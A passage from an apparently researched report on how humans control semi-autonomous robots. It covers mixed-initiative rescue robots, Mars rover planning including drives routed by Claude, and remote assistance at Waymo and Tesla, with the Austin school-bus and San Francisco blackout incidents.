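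This time human-initiative switching had the best average, at 328 seconds, followed by mixed initiative at 350 and the joystick alone at 366. Only the difference between human-initiative switching and the joystick alone was statistically significant. Control switched about 15 times per run under mixed initiative and nine times when only the person could switch it.

Chiou and colleagues attribute many of the extra changes to a struggle for control. A volunteer might drive up to a hazard sign to read it while the software's goal was still the middle of the room. The software would then detect a lack of progress and switch to autonomous driving, and the volunteer would switch back. Several volunteers found this intrusive. Runs with more switches by the software took longer (r = 0.68), although slow drivers may have triggered more of them.

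The volunteer and the software were working towards different goals. The volunteer had made a small strategic decision, to look at the sign, and could only tell the robot by driving there. The researchers suggest predicting the person's intention, or letting the person refuse a switch of control in the middle of a manoeuvre. Letting the person refuse would stop most of the struggles, and the software could still take over from someone too distracted to answer.

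### Murphy's objection to the air traffic control comparison

In *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA meeting, Murphy (2015) calls it a fallacy to infer from air traffic control that one supervisor could watch many robots and take over whichever one fails. An air traffic controller handles many aircraft, but in a crisis the controller talks to a pilot, who is sitting in the aircraft and has different skills. A robot has no pilot on board, so the supervisor would have to switch to operating it in the middle of the emergency.

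Suppose a supervisor is checking a picture from one robot when another starts to slide down a bank. The supervisor has to notice the warning, find the right robot, and switch from an overhead map to a camera view near the ground. Then they have to work out which way the robot is facing, what it was trying to do and how it steers. A driver who had been at the controls all along would already know most of this. In her slides, Murphy asks whether anyone could take over in five to eight seconds, and cites studies since the 1970s in which people struggled to take over from failing automation. She concludes that designers can't rely on a person to rescue the robot and need to improve its own software.

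The Australian team's experience is the best reply among these trials. Its operators supervised three or four robots at once, and Robinson and colleagues cite earlier simulation work in which people could manage four to eight partly autonomous ones. The operators mostly gave directions, and drove by hand for only about two minutes per half-hour run. They often took over because a robot was slow or stuck, and a stuck ground robot can usually wait while someone studies its surroundings.

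This reply shows that one person can supervise several robots, but it does not answer Murphy's point about emergencies, which concerned small drones that may not be able to wait. In Brisbane, a safety observer with an emergency stop followed every robot on foot, which a rescue team could not arrange in a collapsed tunnel. One operator said he hardly thought about safety because he knew the observers were there, and that he might have been more stressed without them. The three robots therefore had four people, one supervisor and three observers, compared with the seven that the crew-size rule for drones would require.

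### The robots nobody is watching

Taking over one robot also affects the others, because the operator can't help them at the same time. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one Brisbane operator said. If one tracked robot needed help through a door while another needed driving up a hill, he had to choose which to help first. He gave priority to a robot that he could free in ten seconds and return to autonomous driving.

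The unattended robots keep exploring according to the last priorities the supervisor set, and meanwhile nobody checks whether those priorities are still right. A breakdown may also go unnoticed. The same operator said he had no warning of a motor fault and found out only when he turned to that robot and saw it hadn't moved.

In one run, an operator realised near the end that he had missed a whole branch of the course. He sent a robot towards it, decided it was too slow, and drove it himself as fast as he could, but ran out of time. He didn't blame the oversight on driving, but the run does show that good driving can't always make up for a late strategic decision.

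Even a robot that needs no driving takes some attention. In the first Birmingham experiment, people finished a set of cards in 33 seconds when they had nothing else to do. With a robot waiting, they took 39 to 42 seconds, even when it could drive itself and even though they had been told to put the cards first. Chiou and colleagues think that having the robot on standby was enough to slow them down. Three robots would presumably take more of a supervisor's attention.

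Driving by hand got some of the robots in Brisbane through gaps that the software could not handle, but nobody measured what the unattended robots missed while an operator drove another, so its net value is unknown. The operators spent 70% of the mission time in directed autonomy and at most a few per cent driving, so most of the extra ground covered probably came from telling the robots where to look. A supervisor can give one robot such a direction and return to the map a few seconds later.

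## Mars rovers: scientists choose, rover planners drive

When a rover gets stuck on Mars, nobody can take over with a joystick as the operators in Brisbane could, because signals take too long to arrive. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, puts the one-way delay at roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. For a person steering a road vehicle over a mobile network, the delay is only a fraction of a second.

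Suppose the one-way signal delay is 20 minutes, and a picture from Perseverance, the car-sized rover that NASA landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, shows a dangerous rock ahead. The picture takes 20 minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop takes another 20 to get back. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the rover averages about 93 metres an hour when it steers itself. It would have driven about 62 metres (93 × 40/60) by the time the command arrived.

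The radio schedule is an even tighter limit. Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022) explain in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* that the team usually gets at most one chance to send commands each sol, or Martian day. People therefore have to control the rover before a drive by choosing its route and the conditions under which it must stop, and after the drive by studying what happened and changing the next plan.

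A Mars rover has no real-time operator. The closest equivalent is the rover planner, an engineer who writes the commands for driving and the robotic arm. Scientists are the main strategic decision-makers because they choose what the rover should study.

Planners can choose how much to leave to the rover's software. On Curiosity, an older rover that is still working, they can specify how far each wheel turns, order a drive along an arc, or name a destination and let the software find the way. Jetter, Raule and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, match these options to operational, tactical and strategic involvement by the person. Rover teams use "tactical" and "strategic" differently. On the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, tactical work had to keep to the Martian clock, while strategic work could go at a more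 leisurely pace, according to *Mission Operations of the Mars Exploration Rovers*.

### One planning day

The team's day begins with data from the rover's previous sol (Martian day). The Planetary Society's *Practicing Mars 2020 rover operations, on Earth* describes a rehearsal in which engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) released the rover's data to the team at 7:07 a.m. A separate group, which plans several sols ahead, had already handed over the goals. A scientist called the Tactical Science Lead then organised the people turning those goals into a plan for one sol.

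In Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, Lydia Kivrak of the University of Florida describes a real planning day from the point of view of the team's note-taker. At the kickoff meeting, the team reviews the previous plan and the main decisions ahead. The team already knows whether the rover will drill, grind a rock surface or take pictures, but may still need to settle details.

The scientists then have to agree among themselves. NASA's *Sol 1678* describes a Curiosity planning day when rover planners were available to place the arm on a rock, but the geology group decided that the few rocks within reach weren't worth it and put driving first. In NASA's *Sols 3217-3218*, the scientist who chaired the planning recalls difficult choices between observations because a long drive towards the next drilling site left little time for anything else.

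Rover planners work out whether the rover can reach a target and how many sols the drive would take, and the scientists use this guidance to choose targets. Before anyone unfolds Curiosity's arm, rover planners and specialists in the properties of the ground also assess the risk that the rover will slip (NASA, 2024). USGS's *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4396-4397* reports that Curiosity did not pass this assessment after one drive stopped early, because the pictures didn't show the ground around all its wheels.

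Once the team has settled on a drive, a planner sketches it on a three-dimensional model of the terrain made from orbital and rover pictures. Software turns the sketch into commands, which can run to thousands of lines for a complex activity. The planner also draws keep-out zones around hazards that the rover can't detect. The rover's software recognises dangerous shapes, such as boulders and steep drops, but it can miss a patch of soft sand that looks flat.

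The planners simulate the drive and check the commands against the mission's flight rules, which are restrictions meant to prevent unsafe behaviour. Colleagues also review the drive. One of three rover planners on a Curiosity shift wrote on a NASA blog about programming the arm and helping to review the drive. The whole team goes over the locked plan once more at a final meeting before others send it to Mars. The note-taker finishes about six hours after planning began.

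### Who can refuse what

Scientists can refuse to spend time on a rock, and engineers can object that a rock is too risky to drill. Maimone and colleagues describe two disputes over drilling risk from 2025.

In March, the scientists wanted the rover to grind a patch on a rock called Great Mountain. The drill has two stabilisers that press against the rock, and the engineers noted that the surface was more uneven than their guidelines allowed. The team went ahead anyway because the scientists were so interested. The stabilisers slipped early on, and the rover stopped without making a usable patch.

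In July, the scientists pushed to try the drill on a rather small rock. The engineers expected the rock to rotate under the drill and debated whether this could damage the rover. They concluded that the worst likely result was a fault, in which case the rover would stop and the team would lose time recovering. They went ahead. The rock moved and the rover stopped, but by then the drill had gone deep enough for the scientists to study the drilled patch.

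The July dispute suggests how the team divides these decisions, though Maimone and colleagues don't describe a formal veto. The scientists' interest can outweigh the engineers' doubts when only a day or two is at risk, but the engineers presumably decide when the rover might break. This division is sensible because the scientists know what an observation is worth and can choose to risk their own time on it. The account comes from engineers, though, and the scientists might remember the arguments differently.

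The engineers are also in a position to object, because the project's managers gave the teams that deal with changing terrain some independence and a voice at the highest levels. A rover planner can spend hours deciding whether to object and bring a simulation to the meeting, while a rescue pilot has to refuse the mission specialist's instruction on the spot.

### Limits instead of a takeover

The rover carries out its commands with nobody watching. How much it decides for itself depends on the driving mode the planners chose for each stretch. Maimone and colleagues give the distances driven up to December 2025.

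| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Maps the ground ahead and steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Maps the ground ahead but stops at a hazard instead of avoiding it | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth, even if it is also mapping the ground | 23.4% |

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover used its navigation software, AutoNav, to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of its distance. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, explain that their own figure of over 90% includes unguarded drives, during which the software mapped the ground but did not influence the route. The rover could choose its own path for about three quarters of the distance.

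The rover can stop itself in every mode. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that its software checks for dozens of faults eight times a second while it moves, and for several others about once a metre. For each drive, the planners set limits on how far the rover may tilt, how far its suspension may bend and which way it may face. If it exceeds any of these limits, it stops and will not execute driving commands until the fault has been cleared. Some stops are routine. Most autonomous drives, for example, end when they reach a time limit. Of the first 169 drives, 15 ended in an unexpected fault.

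On sol 548, in 2022, the planners sent the rover on a 200-metre drive with a slip limit of 60%, meaning it would stop if more than 60% of its wheels' motion failed to move it forward. After 20 metres, it measured 65.5% slip while crossing a sandy ripple and stopped. This surprised the planners because the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less trouble.

They studied the data and raised the limit to 90% for a second attempt on sol 551. The rover moved forward a little, then stopped because it had exceeded a separate limit on average slip. The planners saw that another wheel was now near the top of the ripple and decided to keep going instead of backing away. On sol 555, with all the slip limits changed, the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres.

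A driver on the spot might have felt the wheels spin and tried again within a minute. The planners needed a week to make the same kind of decision, and they could make it because the rover had stopped before it dug itself in. They also revised the limits twice, which met Baum and Laux's condition for counting a standing limit as control.

The planners can also take back the choice of route from AutoNav. For two months in 2024, AutoNav could not find an acceptable route through an area with dense rocks and slopes steeper than its 16-degree limit. The planners specified the rover's path themselves, one plan at a time, though nobody steered the rover while it moved.

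Rover planners sometimes switch off a safeguard. The rover measures its slip by comparing successive pictures, and late in 2024 it reached ground so featureless that the comparison kept failing, which stopped two drives. For the next drive, the planners disabled that fault and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving, and the ground had been firm. The failures continued for 26 metres, then the pictures improved. The risk was well reasoned, but it shows that the rover's protection depends on the judgment of the people who set its limits for each drive.

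Perseverance has also gained some control over its timetable. The team on Earth used to fix the time of each activity in advance. Since 5 October 2023, software called On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule according to conditions on Mars and how long each activity actually takes (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%.

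### The drives that an AI model planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. AutoNav had steered the rover for years, but between waypoints that people chose. Planners usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover starts a new set of instructions at each one.

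JPL's engineers gave the model high-resolution pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. They also supplied information from their years of driving the rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The model identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It then reviewed and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

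The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its positions and any hazards on the way. They also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one narrow corridor, pictures from the ground that the model had not seen gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, and the planners divided the route more precisely than the model had. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

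JPL's announcement slightly overstates the model's role. It describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", although planners changed it before the drive. It also says that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, but the planners also had pictures taken from the ground, which they used to correct the route at the ripples. A simulation can test a route only against the terrain data it is given, so checking 500,000 variables does not make up for a poorer view of the sand.

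The two successful drives are weak evidence of how well the model plans. Neither JPL nor Anthropic compares the model's routes with routes people drew for the same ground. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several paths as it drove, so its own navigation could have compensated for small mistakes in the plan. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, but it gives no measurements and has an interest in the result.

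The model took over part of the rover planner's job, the tactical task of choosing a route through the rocks. Neither account suggests that the model chose the rover's destination or what to study there. Engineers decided what information to give it, corrected the route and sent the commands. In Baum and Laux's terms, their approval was a gate and not merely a veto. JPL runs the rover on NASA's behalf and would have been accountable for a stranded rover, whoever had planned the route.

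JPL does not appear to have announced another such drive in 2026. When Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October, breaking the record for distance driven beyond Earth, JPL still described the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

### Control without anyone at the controls

Mars rovers support the view that people can keep strong control of a robot without steering it or watching it live. Scientists decide where the rover goes, and engineers decide what risks it may take to get there. Several people examine a plan before the rover moves, with far more time to think than someone steering it live would have. If something goes wrong, the team can usually trace the decision back to people who understood the risk, which is one condition philosophers set for meaningful human control.

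Rover planners can't foresee everything, so the rover has to respond on its own when something unexpected happens. In 2023, Perseverance's steering wheels jammed against rocks that planners could not have fully seen, because only the tips showed above the ground. The motors stalled and the rover stopped, as it was supposed to.

A limit on slip, tilt or motor current is the best answer to the objection because it responds to the symptom, so no one has to foresee the cause. The planners didn't need to know about buried rocks for the rover to stop when it hit one.

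But the stop itself was doing damage. Verma and colleagues found that in four of the stalls the brakes had closed before the motor had slowed enough, which can seriously damage both. The engineers allow each of these motors five such events over the mission, and one steering motor had three within 156 sols. They halted driving, traced the problem to motors that shared a brake circuit, and changed nine software settings to prevent it. They corrected this unintended response only after the rover had repeated it, and a less durable motor might have failed the first time.

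Signs of trouble can also reach rover planners too late. In 2009 the Spirit rover became embedded in soft soil, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. A driver controlling it in real time could have reacted as the wheels began to sink, though that might not have saved the rover.

The objection becomes more serious as rovers go further between human checks. In 2022, Perseverance covered 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone on Earth confirming where it was at the start of each sol. In February 2026 it found its position by matching its own pictures to an orbital map, and its engineers want to use this capability for drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan. The rover would then cover more ground based on the same few hours of human judgement.

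Humans have strong control over the rover's goal, its route and the amount of risk it takes, but much weaker control over what happens in the moment. The arrangement works largely because a stationary rover is usually safe. No other vehicle will hit it and it carries no passengers, so the team can take a week to get it over a ripple. Limits set in advance would protect people less well around a robot that could hurt someone by stopping.

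## Waymo: remote staff who answer questions but do not steer

Unlike a Mars rover, a driverless taxi can do harm just by stopping, for instance if it blocks an ambulance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, keeps people on duty day and night to help when a car's software can't interpret a situation. These agents, who work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, have no steering wheel or pedals and don't watch the cars drive. A car sends one of them a question, the agent answers, and the car goes on driving itself.

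In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a request to a remote agent. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened a moment earlier. The agent says which lane is closed and is then free to take a request from another car.

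Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if its software could confidently go on without help. The simplest requests are to check whether the car is empty or clean, and harder ones are to find a way around an obstacle. Waymo sends each request only to an agent it has certified for that kind of task.

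Agents can influence the car's route by marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane, or proposing a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a blocked, narrow street had to make room for a truck. Waymo's cars normally keep out of private driveways, and an agent's guidance helped this one make more room than it otherwise would have.

The car keeps sensing and making decisions while it waits for an answer. McNamara says the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before an agent answers, presumably because the obstacle moves or the car gets a better view. When an answer arrives, the software checks it against the car's current surroundings and can reject it. In a video McNamara cites, the car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. If a stopped car can't get going again even with remote help, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

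More senior agents, all in the United States, deal with collisions, the police and towing. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software handled the braking before the impact, and McNamara says that Waymo doesn't design remote assistance to prevent collisions.

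These senior agents also have a tool that comes close to steering. They can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the wheels at a fixed angle. McNamara wrote in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

A remote agent who waits for requests can't easily help when the car hasn't sent one. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argues that a shooting in Austin, Texas, exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help.

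### Who decides what

The passenger makes one strategic decision, the destination. Waymo makes most of the others, including where the cars may operate, when they should send a request and how many agents to employ. It can also take the whole fleet off the road. The software chooses nearly all the manoeuvres and does all the steering and braking.

In Koopman's scheme the agent is a decider. The agent's decisions are mostly tactical, though some may not look like decisions. Proposing a path around a parked lorry is clearly a choice of manoeuvre, but the car's next manoeuvre may also depend on a factual answer, such as whether a lane is closed.

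Agents know much less about the wider task than the mission specialist in a rescue crew does. The specialist has followed the search from the start and will see the result of each instruction. A Waymo agent typically deals with a car for a few seconds.

The companies disagree about what this job resembles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). McNamara, a former naval aviator, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because they follow an entire flight, whereas his agents don't continuously monitor anything. He is right about the difference, but it also gives an agent less chance to notice a mistake.

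### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The road was undivided, with two through-lanes in each direction. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

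1. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance that read, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time heading east.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
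6. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A vehicle behind it did the same.

There was no collision. Texas law required the car to stay where it was, and it did until the agent answered. Five other vehicles also broke the law, so a human driver might well have done no better.

The NTSB calls its account preliminary, but its description of the question, the answer and the car's movement is unlikely to change much. The NTSB has not explained why the agent said "No". The agent may have misread the picture, had a poor view of the lights or misunderstood the question. The NTSB also doesn't say how long the agent looked, whether the software had its own evidence that the stop arms were out, or what the car would have done without an answer.

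The last point matters because Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for another reason. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo reported that a software defect could let cars that had stopped for a bus set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software of 3,067 vehicles before the January incident. The car may therefore have moved because of the agent's answer alone, or because of that answer combined with a fault that the update hadn't fixed.

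Blaming remote staff for the whole series of violations would be unfair. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by the time the NTSB opened its investigation, but the NTSB has published an agent's wrong answer in only one case.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB has since begun investigating a further passing, in Austin on 25 March. On 9 November the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements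 and had received no citations since March. The NTSB has yet to announce a probable cause. CBS News reported at the outset that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean early 2027 at the earliest.

The agent's answer affected one car for a few seconds, but Waymo made a much larger decision when it refused the Austin school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

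Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that there had been no collisions in these incidents and that the cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman thinks they broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as people do, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. The claims can't both be right about violations, and neither statement includes the figures needed to check it.

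### Senator Markey's questions to seven companies

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, asking each company 14 questions about its remote staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) sets out what he learned and what the companies withheld.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles get help. McNamara called the figure a trade secret and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, since most requests never need an answer. May Mobility said its numbers weren't comparable with other companies' and could mislead people.

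A raw count could mislead because it includes requests that resolved themselves. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan, which would exclude those requests, but Waymo kept that figure confidential too. Without it, nobody outside the company can judge how much the cars depend on people, or whether that dependence is shrinking as fast as McNamara suggests.

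Waymo was the only company with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in two cities in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office regards this as an unnecessary risk because road rules differ between countries. (Motional also has a few agents who can't get a US licence because of a disability.) McNamara replies that the overseas agents must have clean driving records and good English, that Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve, and that they don't handle the most complex emergencies.

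Training in American school bus law seems more useful here than a licence of either kind. The Austin case doesn't support the objection to overseas staff, because the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan. In his report, Markey asks whether that agent held a US licence but doesn't mention where the agent was.

The report has stronger grounds for questioning the companies' assurance that a vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office cites the Austin bus case as a reason to doubt this.

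This assurance is more convincing for proposed paths than for answers to the car's questions. If an agent proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. If the car asks whether a bus has active signals, its software may have been unable to determine this itself, and would then have little to check the answer against. McNamara says that the software can reject any suggestion, but his specific claim about unsafe advice concerns paths. The car in Austin could have followed a clear path past the bus and still broken the law.

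One remedy could be to let a single agent's "yes" keep the car waiting but require a second agent to agree with a "no" before the car moves. This would take more time and staff, but few questions bear so directly on children's safety.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' use of remote staff and says he is working on legislation, according to a statement from his office.

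### One agent for 43 cars

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's 70 agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per agent. That would be too many for an agent to watch, but the agents only answer requests, so the ratio may be adequate, depending on how often the cars send requests and how long each answer takes.

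Waymo hasn't published how long an agent takes to handle a request or how often cars ask for help, so this example assumes 30 seconds per request and one request per car per hour. At that speed, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars would send 50 requests a minute, keeping an average of 25 agents busy.

Now suppose that something makes every car ask once every ten minutes. The fleet sends 300 requests a minute, and the backlog at first grows by 160 a minute. It doesn't grow for ever if each car stops and waits for its answer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The backlog levels off when the cars still driving send only as many requests as the agents can clear:

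(3,000 − waiting cars) ÷ 10 = 140

This gives 1,600 waiting cars, more than half the fleet. Each waits about 11 minutes (1,600 ÷ 140) for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

The agents can keep up until each car sends a request about once every 21 minutes (3,000 ÷ 140). If requests come more often than that, waiting times rise quickly. The danger comes from events that affect many cars at once, because a company that staffs for the usual number of requests will have too few agents when cars across a whole city send them at the same time.

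The simplified example assumes that every car is on the road at the same time and that any agent can answer any question. It also ignores requests that resolve themselves.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, which delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

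Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had managed the early stages without much trouble. As they met more dark junctions towards evening, they sent more requests and increasingly overloaded the agents, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. (The resemblance to the 1,600 cars in the example is a coincidence. The officials were counting stops over the whole outage, not cars waiting at one moment.)

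The power cut produced the kind of queue the example describes, but the example's numbers don't explain it. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an agent and taken place within a single hour, the cars would have sent about 117 requests a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could have handled that.

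Either the requests took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 agents were free to answer them, or the cars sent many requests that didn't lead to a crossing. Some agents would have been busy with other cities, and Waymo may have had a different number on duty in December. Markey asked for the missing figures two months later.

The filing also says that the cars wait at a dark junction until an agent has dealt with their request. This is hard to reconcile with the view of the agent as an adviser whom the software can do without. In Baum and Laux's terms, the agent's approval was a gate, so a slow answer delayed the car.

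People outside the cars also had trouble getting help. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo also blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority. A firefighter who could see that a car had to move therefore had no quick way to tell anyone who could help.

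In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative says that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", though even a small number is serious during a city-wide emergency.

Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts but became a hazard in this large one. Waymo has since given the software more information about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively.

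Reducing requests is sensible, because keeping hundreds of extra agents for a rare power cut would be expensive. But it also leaves more of the judgement to the software, and successfully changing how the cars handle dark traffic lights wouldn't show that they can cope with other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should now require some proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake, which could bring down the phone network along with the traffic lights. McNamara says a car that loses contact with remote assistance can find a suitable place to pull over, but there may be few such places after an earthquake.

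### Whether the agents are responsible for safety

Waymo argues that its remote agents have limited responsibility because the software is always in charge of the driving. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the company described an agent's information as "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He considers an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light to be doing part of the driving, and says this happened in a reported Waymo mishap.

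The Austin incident supports Koopman on this point. The car was stopped, an agent supplied a fact about the road, and the car moved. Even if the software could have kept the car stopped, the agent took part in a safety decision.

Koopman goes further and suggests that a car asking for help may drop for a few tens of seconds to Level 2 of the SAE scale, at which a human driver must supervise the automation continuously. This is less persuasive because a Waymo agent can only answer questions and cannot brake as a Level 2 driver can. Treating the agent as the driver would impose a duty the agent cannot carry out. It is more reasonable to expect the agent to answer carefully and to say when the picture isn't good enough.

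Waymo controls how the question is worded, what the agent sees on the screen and how long the agent has to answer. McNamara says the company measures agents by correctness and handling time, so an agent has a reason to hurry. An agent who makes a mistake loses their certification at once and must retrain before answering live requests again. This is fair if the agent was careless, but if the question was confusing or the camera view was poor, the next agent may make the same mistake.

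Koopman says the real issue is whether the car and the agent are safe enough together. That makes the company the natural party to hold responsible, and he thinks the states have been too lenient with Waymo. He writes that a human driver who had passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while state regulators had imposed no discernible penalty on Waymo. He proposes something like the points system for human drivers. After repeated dangerous violations, a company would have to suspend its service or keep its cars out of certain conditions.

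## Tesla: remote staff who take the wheel

Tesla's remote staff can drive the car, which Waymo's agents can't. Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025 and added Dallas and Houston in 2026. When one of its cars is stuck and nothing else has worked, an employee in an office may briefly become its real-time operator, steering, accelerating and braking it over a mobile network at up to 10 miles an hour.

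### When staff may drive

Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, described the arrangement to Senator Markey in a letter of 26 March 2026. Staff in Austin and in Palo Alto, California, help only when the car's software or a rider requests it. They watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when Tesla's internal software assigns it to them.

Before driving the car themselves, remote staff can advise it, change its path, nudge it forwards or backwards, restart its systems, or change its destination. Steakley calls direct control the "final escalation maneuver", used when staff have exhausted everything else. It lets them move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

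The car's software has to grant access before remote staff can drive. It checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car, then limits speed and acceleration. Steakley says in one answer that a takeover can begin at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be at a standstill. Under either condition, nobody can take over a car in moving traffic.

Remote operators can't take over until the car has almost stopped, so they can free a stuck car but can't prevent a crash at normal speed. If the car is about to run a red light at 40 mph, the software has to deal with that by itself. Steakley maintains that the software can drive safely without remote help in both common and uncommon situations.

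A remote driver's mistake also affects the car's movement more directly than an adviser's. A Waymo car can reject a path that an agent proposes, but a Tesla turns when its remote operator turns the wheel. Steakley doesn't mention automatic braking among the safeguards on remote driving, and if Tesla's cars have it, it didn't prevent the crashes described below.

Tesla's operators can also make decisions at every level. The passenger normally chooses the destination, but an operator can change it, pick a way out of a blocked street and then steer the car. Steakley doesn't mention a second person at the screen as mission specialist.

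### Five crashes

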